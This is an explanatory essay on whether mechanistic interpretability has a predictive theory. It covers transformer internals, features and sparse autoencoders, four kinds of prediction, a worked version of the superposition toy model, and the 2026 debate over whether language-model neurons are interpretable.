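# Does Mechanistic Interpretability Have a Predictive Theory?

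## What does mechanistic interpretability study, and what would a predictive theory of it do?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal parts of a trained neural network and how they produce its behaviour. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure makes many small corrections to the weights until the network does well on its training examples. Engineers design this procedure, but they do not write the steps by which the finished network translates a sentence or refuses a request, and in most cases they do not know what those steps are. Researchers in this field try to recover those steps, much as a programmer might work backwards from a compiled program to readable source code.

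*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who used it from 2020 to distinguish this work from methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier is most sensitive to. The paper counts four meanings now in use. The strictest requires a causal account of how a network's intermediate steps turn input into output, and the loosest covers any research on interpreting AI. The strict meaning matters most here because a causal account implies that changing a step should change the output in a particular way.

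Many researchers already include prediction in how they define their goal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the term "mechanistic explanation" for descriptions that are localized, compositional, testable by interventions and predictive on new examples. A predictive theory would go beyond these definitions by stating principles from which researchers could derive the result of an experiment before running it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as still "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement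 than on compact mathematical laws. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to understand networks fully by taking them apart, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a substantial shift over the past year towards nearer-term safety work.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most of the networks that researchers study are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given a stretch of text, a transformer computes a probability for every possible next piece of text.

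A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then looks up a list of numbers for each token. These lists are the starting values of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The length of each list is the stream's dimension. An activation is any number or list of numbers that the network computes between input and output.

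A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, each of which computes three shorter lists from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head compares that position's query with the key of each position it can draw on, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It scales the results and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the mixture to the stream. If the word "France" gets a high weight, information about France moves to the current position.

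The other part is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream's list by a matrix of weights to get a longer list, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. In the original design, this function changes negative entries to zero. Multiplying by a second matrix returns the list to the stream's length. Each entry in the long middle list is the activation of one neuron.

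Both parts add their output to what is already in the stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream at any depth therefore equals the initial token lists plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written, leaving aside some rescaling between layers. Researchers can use this sum to ask what a single head contributed, but the answer is rarely complete. Later parts read the total and transform it nonlinearly, so one head's contribution can alter what many others write. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

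### Why knowing every weight is not enough

Anyone with the weights can repeat the computation and record every activation, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. A weight means very little on its own because it is one factor in one term of a long sum, and its effect depends on all the other weights and on the input.

Even small networks are hard to understand fully. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, has a collection of networks called *AlgZoo*, which have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. As of January 2026, the largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. A substantial effort had not produced the same understanding of a network with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest number correctly 95.3%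 of the time.

ARC did decipher part of that network. The network is recurrent, so it reads one number at a time and updates its sixteen neurons after each. Neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the other fourteen. At each step, neuron 2's activation becomes roughly the sum of the pair's previous activations. Neuron 4's becomes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. If the inputs are 3, 1 and 5, the pair's activations go from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). Their sum is always the largest number so far, so the pair tracks the running maximum. ARC extended this interpretation to three more neurons. Most of the remaining eleven have denser connections, and the analysis stalled there.

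Capable language models have also had mixed success at reading weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes sessions in which a language model received the raw weights of an image classifier and had to say what the classifier was for. It recognised one set of weights as belonging to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and described another as working with grayscale strokes, which fits its training on handwritten Japanese characters. The wording and the network shape were the same in both sessions, so the weights must have carried information about the task. Yet the language model mistook a satellite image classifier, which had 99.57% accuracy, for a classifier of animal photographs. In the CIFAR-10 session, it wrote part of the reason, which is that it could calculate which outputs form pairs but not which member of a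 pair is which. The category names come from the training data, and the weights reflect them only indirectly.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Since single weights explain so little, researchers look for better units. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so the preferred unit is now the feature, a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the text being about the colour green. The field has no agreed formal definition of a feature, but Barez and colleagues use the term for a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it. In practice this is usually a direction, a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers in a list of activations. One proposed reason that neurons are polysemantic is superposition, the hypothesis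 that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network, whether heads, MLPs or features, that together carry out one computation.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

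A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers treat these directions as candidate features. The rewriting loses information, sometimes a lot of it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on GPT-4, then one of the leading language models, in which researchers replaced real activations with the output of an SAE that had 16 million directions. GPT-4's performance at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

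To find out what a part of a network does, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes the part's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose a researcher stores an activation while the network processes "the capital of Italy is" and inserts it while the network processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information about which country the prompt names. The test doesn't show whether the activation also carries information common to both prompts, such as that the answer should be a city.

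### Four working assumptions

These tools are useful only if networks have a certain kind of structure. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions, often implicit, that guide the research.

*Linear representability* is the assumption that features correspond to directions in a model's activation space. The standard example is a direction that researchers found in the residual stream of chat models in 2024, which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the only way a network represents refusal, or a complete one. They also cite features that do not fit the assumption, which they regard as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

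*Locality* means that features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network. In experiments from 2022, researchers traced a language model's recall of facts to particular MLPs, which allows statements such as "this MLP retrieves facts about Paris". Such an experiment can show that one route matters and still miss other routes to the same answer.

*Sparsity* is the assumption that each feature or circuit is active, or makes a difference, on only a small fraction of inputs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a feature for green as written in hexadecimal colour codes. Suppressing this feature changes the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from the code for green to the code for blue, but has no effect on a question about the colour of grass. The method that extracts such features rewards sparse activity, which weakens this kind of evidence for sparsity.

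*Compositionality* means that complex computations arise from simpler pieces working together. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads. A language model shown the sequence "ABABA" can predict "B" because some attention heads find an earlier "A" while others attend to the token that came after it. Neither kind of head could do this alone. Even this well-known circuit accounts for only part of the path from input to output, and does not show how the network recognises a repeating pattern.

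Barez and colleagues discuss a partly different list of core hypotheses and say that none of them has a rigorous proof. Researchers still choose which tools to build based on such assumptions. SAEs, for example, are built on the assumptions of linearity and sparsity.

### Hypothesis, assumption and theory

ARC's two neurons illustrate the difference between three kinds of claim. The first is an informal hypothesis about one network, such as "Neurons 2 and 4 of this network keep a running maximum." Anyone can test it by inspecting the weights, or by feeding in sequences and watching the activations. If it is wrong, we learn little about other networks.

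One working assumption, a version of locality, is that networks keep the quantities they need in small, identifiable groups of neurons. It gave researchers a reason to look for something like the running maximum, but it is hard to refute. The eleven neurons that resisted analysis count against it in this network, yet a defender can reply that the right grouping has not been found yet, or that the assumption holds more often than not. Because the assumption is this flexible, it can guide researchers on where to look, but they cannot derive the result of any particular experiment from it.

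A predictive theory would start from the task, the number of neurons and the training procedure. One could derive from these that networks of this kind will develop a running-maximum pair, and perhaps in what share of training runs. One could then test the theory by training new networks from different random starting points and checking whether they contain the pair. ARC had no such theory; its researchers noticed the pair by inspecting the weights. Simon and colleagues, who are working towards a theory of training, would also require the theory to rest on principles that trace back to the basic description of training, make quantitative statements, and state the limits of where it applies.

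Sharkey and colleagues complain that mechanistic interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they mention several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false.

### Four kinds of prediction

"Predictive" can mean at least four things, and an idea may predict well in one sense and not at all in another. The following sections judge the field's theoretical ideas by these four kinds of prediction.

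**A predictive theory could say what structure researchers will find in a network before anyone looks.** This is the most demanding kind of prediction, and hindsight makes it easy to mistake a later explanation for one. A small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) learned to use a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, where people might have expected it to carry digits. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this method only in retrospect. An explanation of why the network used waves counts as a prediction of structure only if researchers can also use it to say in advance what some other network will contain.

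**What an intervention will do.** Once researchers have found a model's parts, the task is to predict what happens when someone changes one. Even this is hard to predict. Anthropic's researchers studied the feature for hexadecimal green and another for green as an ordinary colour name. The two look alike by the usual descriptions, which are the snippets of text that activate a feature most and the output words it promotes. But suppressing the colour-name feature changes the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the hexadecimal one has no effect.

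The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five such lookalikes, each with one feature that changes the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to pick out that feature by ranking the candidates. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the most-activating snippets, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the promoted words and a list of the later features that each candidate feeds into improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but it suggests that readers can learn little about what a feature does from a plausible label.

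A good enough account of a network's mechanism could let researchers predict how the network will behave on new inputs. Testing covers only a finite number of cases, and a dangerous behaviour may show up only outside them. The strongest claim of this kind that Sharkey and colleagues discuss is that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave.

ARC has predicted the error rate of one very small network from its weights alone. The network has 10 weights, reads two numbers and must point to the smaller one. Its answer depends on whether a multiple of the first number minus a multiple of the second is positive or negative. If the two multipliers were equal, the answer would flip exactly where the numbers are equal, and the network would never be wrong. ARC showed from the weights that in most regions of the input the sign is correct even if the multipliers differ.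 In the other two regions, the multipliers agree to about one part in 2,048. The small mismatch gives wrong answers on a thin wedge of inputs, about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Getting the same precision by trial would have taken tens of thousands of samples. The prediction assumes that the inputs follow a known bell-curve distribution, and there is no such guarantee for the inputs users give a language model.

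**A predictive theory would give the size of an explanation's error, or at least a limit on it, before researchers build and test the explanation.** Nearly every explanation of a network leaves something out, and it matters whether the missing part accounts for a hundredth of the behaviour or half of it. In the GPT-4 experiment, researchers measured a loss of this kind, but only after they had built the SAE and run it. ARC lacked such a theory even for its 432-weight network. By extending the idea behind the running maximum, ARC built a network by hand that solves the same task with 99% accuracy. That is a good sign that the idea works, but it does not explain why the trained network scores 95.3%, because ARC's description of each neuron in that network is approximate and ARC had no account of how the approximations add up.

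Progress on this fourth kind has come mainly in untrained networks, which have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a way to calculate the average output of a wide network with random weights from those weights, using less computation than running the network on random inputs. The paper names trained networks, whose weights gain structure during training, as a key open challenge.

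## What does the superposition hypothesis predict, and do real models bear it out?

Superposition is the closest thing mechanistic interpretability has had to a shared theory. The idea that networks pack many features into few dimensions gave researchers an explanation for polysemantic neurons, and so a reason to train SAEs instead of studying neurons directly. It also comes with a small mathematical model that researchers can use to calculate when features should share a direction, and they can test these predictions by training a network. In the second half of 2026, several researchers disputed whether neurons in real language models look the way the theory had led the field to expect.

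### The toy model

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions and still recover them. Directions at right angles to one another do not interfere, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m of them. If the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with m. The features then interfere with one another, because activating one also produces a faint signal for every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

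The toy model takes a list x of n made-up features. Each feature is zero with some probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The transpose of the same matrix, Wᵀ, expands those m numbers back to n. The network then adds a constant to each entry (the bias, b) and applies ReLU, the function that changes negative numbers to zero:

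x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. WᵀW has a row and a column for every feature, and each entry gives the effect of one feature on the output for another. A network with at least as many dimensions as features could have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If two features' directions overlap, the off-diagonal entries for that pair are nonzero.

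Training reduces the loss, a measure of error. In the toy model, the loss is the squared difference between each feature and its recovered value, multiplied by the feature's importance Iᵢ and added up:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance is a stand-in for the fact that some properties of an input matter more to a task than others.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network on 20 features with five dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version they trained without the ReLU always stored the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the network did the same as long as every feature was always active. As features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones along overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones followed as sparsity increased further. At first,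 the overlapping features formed opposite pairs, in which one feature's direction is exactly the negative of the other's. More complicated arrangements replaced these pairs as the network stored more features. The results looked much the same with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

### A case worked by hand

An example with two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p, independently of the other. An active feature takes a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

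The network could use its one dimension to represent only the first feature. It then recovers that feature perfectly but has no information about the second, so its best prediction for the second is the average value, p/2. The expected loss is the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, the two features could share the dimension with weights +1 and −1 and no bias. The network stores the difference x₁ − x₂, and its two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first feature is 0.6 and the second is inactive, the stored number is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which are both correct. If the first is 0.6 and the second is 0.2, the stored number is 0.4 and the outputs are 0.4 and 0, which are both off by 0.2. In general, each output is off by the smaller of the two values, so there is an error only when both features are active. The square of the smaller of two uniform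 random numbers averages 1/6. With two outputs and a probability of p² that both features are active, the expected loss is p²/3.

Sharing wins when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means p < 4/7.

For features active a tenth of the time, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 0.0033, and dedicating it to one feature gives 0.0308, about nine times as much. For features that are always active, sharing gives four times the loss of dedicating. The threshold of 4/7 comes from comparing only these two arrangements. A small positive bias would reduce the loss from sharing further, so the best available network switches from sharing to dedicating somewhat above 4/7.

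Sharing the dimension only helps because of the ReLU. Without it, if only the first feature were active, with a value of 0.6, the output for the second would be −0.6. The expected loss from sharing would then be 2p/3, which is worse than dedicating the dimension to one feature at every value of p. With the ReLU, if the second feature is r times as important as the first, sharing gives a lower expected loss when p is below 4r/(2 + 5r). A second feature with a tenth of the importance therefore has to be active less than 16% of the time for sharing to be better.

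Sharing a dimension causes errors only when both features are active, so two features that never occur together could share one without error, however unrelated they are. The theory therefore predicts that a layer short of dimensions will tend to combine features that seldom appear in the same input, whether or not they are related.

This is a prediction of structure in the previous section's demanding sense, because one can derive which directions a network will learn from the probabilities and importances, then train the network to check whether it learns them.

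### From the toy to a real network

In the toy model, the researcher decides what the features are, how often each is active and how much it matters. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, so nobody can calculate a threshold like 4/7 for one of its neurons. Finding that list is a major aim of the field. Only qualitative expectations carry over to real models. Networks should represent more features than they have dimensions, rare features should be the most likely to overlap, and networks with more dimensions should need less overlap. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

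Superposition in the residual stream means more features than the stream has dimensions, while superposition in an MLP means more features than the layer has neurons, and a network could have one without the other. Rotating all the directions in the stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean anything. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own directions special. A feature may therefore line up with a neuron, though it does not have to.

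Polysemantic neurons do not establish superposition either, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out in its title. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents exactly two features, but the features' directions lie halfway between the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the layer has a dimension for each. Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, and researchers adopted it partly to explain them, so those neurons cannot also count as a successful prediction.

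### Rereading the founding evidence

The first challenge to the neuron side of the theory came from Nick Cammarata, who had helped build the case for it. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the standard examples of superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

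The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread out over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. This reading fits the toy model, since photographs of dogs seldom contain cars. But the toy model recovers a shared feature only because Wᵀ reads the right combination back out, so in a real network some later neuron should do the same. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. The two researchers published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of none published by others.

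InceptionV1's last layer had been another reason for pessimism, because people who examined its neurons could make sense of almost none of them. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, leaving the size and training data unchanged, and found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, changes that added no neurons should not have fixed it. But a defender of superposition could reply that the redesign may have reduced the crowding that leads to superposition, since Cammarata's own diagnosis was that flaws in the old architecture made the later layers "overflow".

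In the essay's most direct test, Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, as a small network runs out of neurons, it should use the same neuron for unrelated things. Instead, neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network would have separate neurons for particular kinds.

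How much this counts against superposition depends partly on the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues had in mind a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with its own neuron. By that definition, the broad car neuron does combine several features. But superposition also requires that some combination of the small network's neurons still separate one kind of car from another. If the network has lost that distinction, it has stored only one coarse feature. A probe trained on the small network's activations could help show whether the network still makes the distinction.

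Cammarata offers an alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it begins to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. If recursive generalization is right, we should find a chain of related steps in the neuron's history, whereas superposition allows an unrelated feature to appear wherever it interferes least.

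For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's output. Each neuron in a modern MLP computes two numbers from the stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can have different meanings.

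Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But these estimates used different models, tools and criteria, so the difference between them does not measure how much neurons have changed. Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and advises against relying on it heavily.

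Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that researchers can read networks directly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company, and there is some on both sides.

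### How many neurons matter at once?

If a language model's neurons are a good unit for explanation, only a few of them should matter for any one token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs, and they used this to trace circuits of neurons. This removed one practical reason for preferring SAEs.

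*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested the idea on a larger scale in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations among the chosen experts' neurons to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

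This result rules out the possibility that each feature consists of tiny contributions from a great many neurons, because deleting the weak contributions would then have ruined the model. It does much less to distinguish superposition from its rivals. The toy model also needs features to be rare, and its ReLU already discards small amounts of noise, so a supporter of superposition could also expect weak activations to be fairly dispensable. Superposition and its rivals differ on whether the strong activations of one neuron have anything in common, and counting neurons does not show whether they do.

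That measurement came from a single model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar one for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLPs. The post reversed the earlier test by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still increased about twentyfold.

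| Dense family | Size range (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the budget. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount and a stricter requirement. Even so, an explanation that has to mention 286,000 neurons for one token is long, whatever fraction of the network it leaves out. The increase is consistent with both Cammarata's account and the superposition hypothesis, because on both, a larger network has room to separate things that a smaller one combined, and so can use more specialised units on the same token. The finding is relevant to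 how easy a large model is to understand, much more than to why its neurons respond as they do.

Some of the apparent order in mixture-of-experts models may also come from the router. An expert's neurons look very selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends to that expert. In two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping with an ordinary clustering method and found that the neurons looked almost as selective. The post does not include this check for the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, and inneratom-ai warns that the Qwen model's router depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not transfer.

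The 7.8% figure for that model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues did not apply their rule to a shared expert that processes every token. If that expert's neurons are included, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. A rule that ranks all the active neurons together keeps 12% at the same loss.

### Can a description predict when a neuron fires?

A neuron could activate on few inputs and still be hard to interpret, so researchers write a short description of what it responds to and test the description on text they did not use to write it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sets out two tests, one observational and one that intervenes on the neuron. The observational test is strict because it treats a description as the claim that the neuron activates on all inputs that mention a concept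 and on no others, so a description can fail by being too narrow or too broad.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions. A second model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions are about the right subject, but random text is an easy alternative. If a neuron is supposed to respond to Colorado, a passage about Utah would be a harder test than a recipe.

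The same accuracy is less useful in practice when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong on 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron fires in them. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50, while the neuron would fire in only one. An accuracy of 95% shows that a description carries information about a neuron, but it is far from enough to tell exactly when the neuron fires.

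The second test is closer to the mechanism. The researchers removed a neuron's contribution, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a model had guessed for each token from the neuron's description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this reversed 73% of the damage they counted as recoverable. The description therefore captures much of what the rest of the network uses, but leaves about a quarter unexplained even in the range where descriptions work best.

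The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague or accidental label would probably fail this test, because the description has to lead someone to an input that nobody has seen. However, the test only covers a neuron's strongest activations, so someone could find the text that activates a neuron most and still miss a second, weaker use.

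These tests don't rule out polysemantic neurons. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons drive it and use its output. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range. A description that covers only this range can do well on tests of the model's output and still be wrong about most of the neuron's activations.

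testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a further objection four days after the paper came out. An explanation is most useful where a model does something unfamiliar, and the results could depend on how ordinary the test passages were. The post asks for the same tests on patterns that a model must pick up from the prompt alone, on gibberish, and on malicious prompts. It also proposes a simple standard: a description should tell a researcher more about what the model will do than the prompt already does. A Colorado neuron that fires on a passage about Colorado adds very little by that standard.

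The descriptions are modestly successful at one of the four kinds of prediction, forecasting what a part of the network does on new inputs. The agents work out each description by experimenting on an existing neuron, not by applying a theory of how neurons form, and nobody can derive what one neuron will do from the description of another.

### What neurons write

The work described so far mostly labels a neuron by the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what a neuron outputs. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so the context changes only the size and sign of what it adds. One can therefore ask what that list means regardless of which input activated the neuron.

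One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a prompt about password cracking and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both prompts, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a clear case of polysemanticity, and an automatic description of when it activates did not mention John.

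Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a better test of superposition than a count of active neurons. If a layer packed more features than it had neurons into its outputs, a typical neuron would have to help write several unrelated features. Each time it fired for one, it would also write a little of the others, and the rest of the layer would have to cancel the surplus. The low figure counts against that arrangement, at least for contributions large enough to detect, but it depends on someone's judgement of which concepts are related.

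Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. An explanation that crosses several layers would be much harder to write if each layer encoded information in its own way.

Facts were spread over many neurons, and the researchers usually had to change a lot of them before a model got a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. The superposition hypothesis made this spread look like evidence of tangled storage. The finding allows a simpler explanation, that many neurons with meanings of their own each contribute part of the answer.

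Both researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, where most of the *Toy Models* team worked, so support for the neuron view does not come only from Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by their inputs and outputs. These neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The steering result bears on the second kind of prediction, because the researchers used a reading of each neuron to choose an intervention and then checked its effect.

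### Overlap in the stream

None of this shows that superposition is absent from language models. Linsefors (2026, *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer, but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

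One of Linsefors's reasons is that the stream needs compression more, because all the layers write to it and it has to carry whatever a later part of the network may use. Another is that if features overlapped both in the stream and among the neurons, there would be too much interference. Linsefors doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile for the network.

The most concrete reason comes from counting the components a model uses. Researchers at Goodfire developed adversarial parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple components so that only a small fraction of them are needed to account for its behaviour on any one input. If MLPs performed more separate computations than they have neurons, we would expect more active components than neurons. According to Linsefors, the method finds fewer. The result could have gone the other way, but how strong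 this evidence is depends on the method not merging computations that the network keeps separate.

Small models show that superposition among neurons is possible in principle. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network that computes absolute values for features in superposition. A later toy model, in which 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 separate ReLU functions, is weaker evidence. Its loss was lower than computing only 50 of the functions would allow, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of inputs into the training targets. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

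The best evidence for superposition in the residual stream appeared in August 2026, before the dispute over neurons began. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each token has two lists of 256 numbers, one for when the network reads it and one for scoring it as a possible next token. Multiplying one token's reading list by another token's scoring list, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives what the researchers call a virtual weight. It measures how much reading the first token directly raises or lowers the second token's score.

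These weights cannot all be sensible. The 4,096 × 4,096 pairs of tokens have about 16.8 million virtual weights, but the two sets of lists contain only about 2.1 million numbers in total, so training cannot set each virtual weight independently. An adjustment that improves one pair will disturb others. The same thing happens in the two-feature case above. For the weights +1 and −1, the table WᵀW has ones on its diagonal and −1 in the other two places. Nothing in the task connects the features, and a network with those two entries at zero would make no errors. But the entries are products of the same two weights that store the features, so the network cannot remove them.

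Turner and colleagues call such unwanted connections interference weights and found a clear one in their transformer. In the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token after "IN" should be "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It does little harm because other parts of the network counteract it.

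The researchers then scored each virtual weight on its effectiveness, which is the size of its effect on the model's output, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Large weights were often ineffective. For example, the push towards "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest effects of "IN". Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of sizes, so a researcher who identifies a circuit from the largest connections can easily pick out noise.

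This is a success for the superposition hypothesis as a prediction of structure. Researchers had reasoned from toy models that weights of this kind should exist, and Turner and colleagues then found an example in a trained transformer. The finding gives only limited support to the rest of the theory. Any network that fits 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions must have overlapping directions, so the finding does not test whether rare features are the first to share directions or how they are arranged. The network is also tiny, with about 2.9 million parameters. However, the example does not depend on how a feature is defined, because its units are tokens, which anyone can count, and the path from "IN" to "utions" bypasses the MLP.

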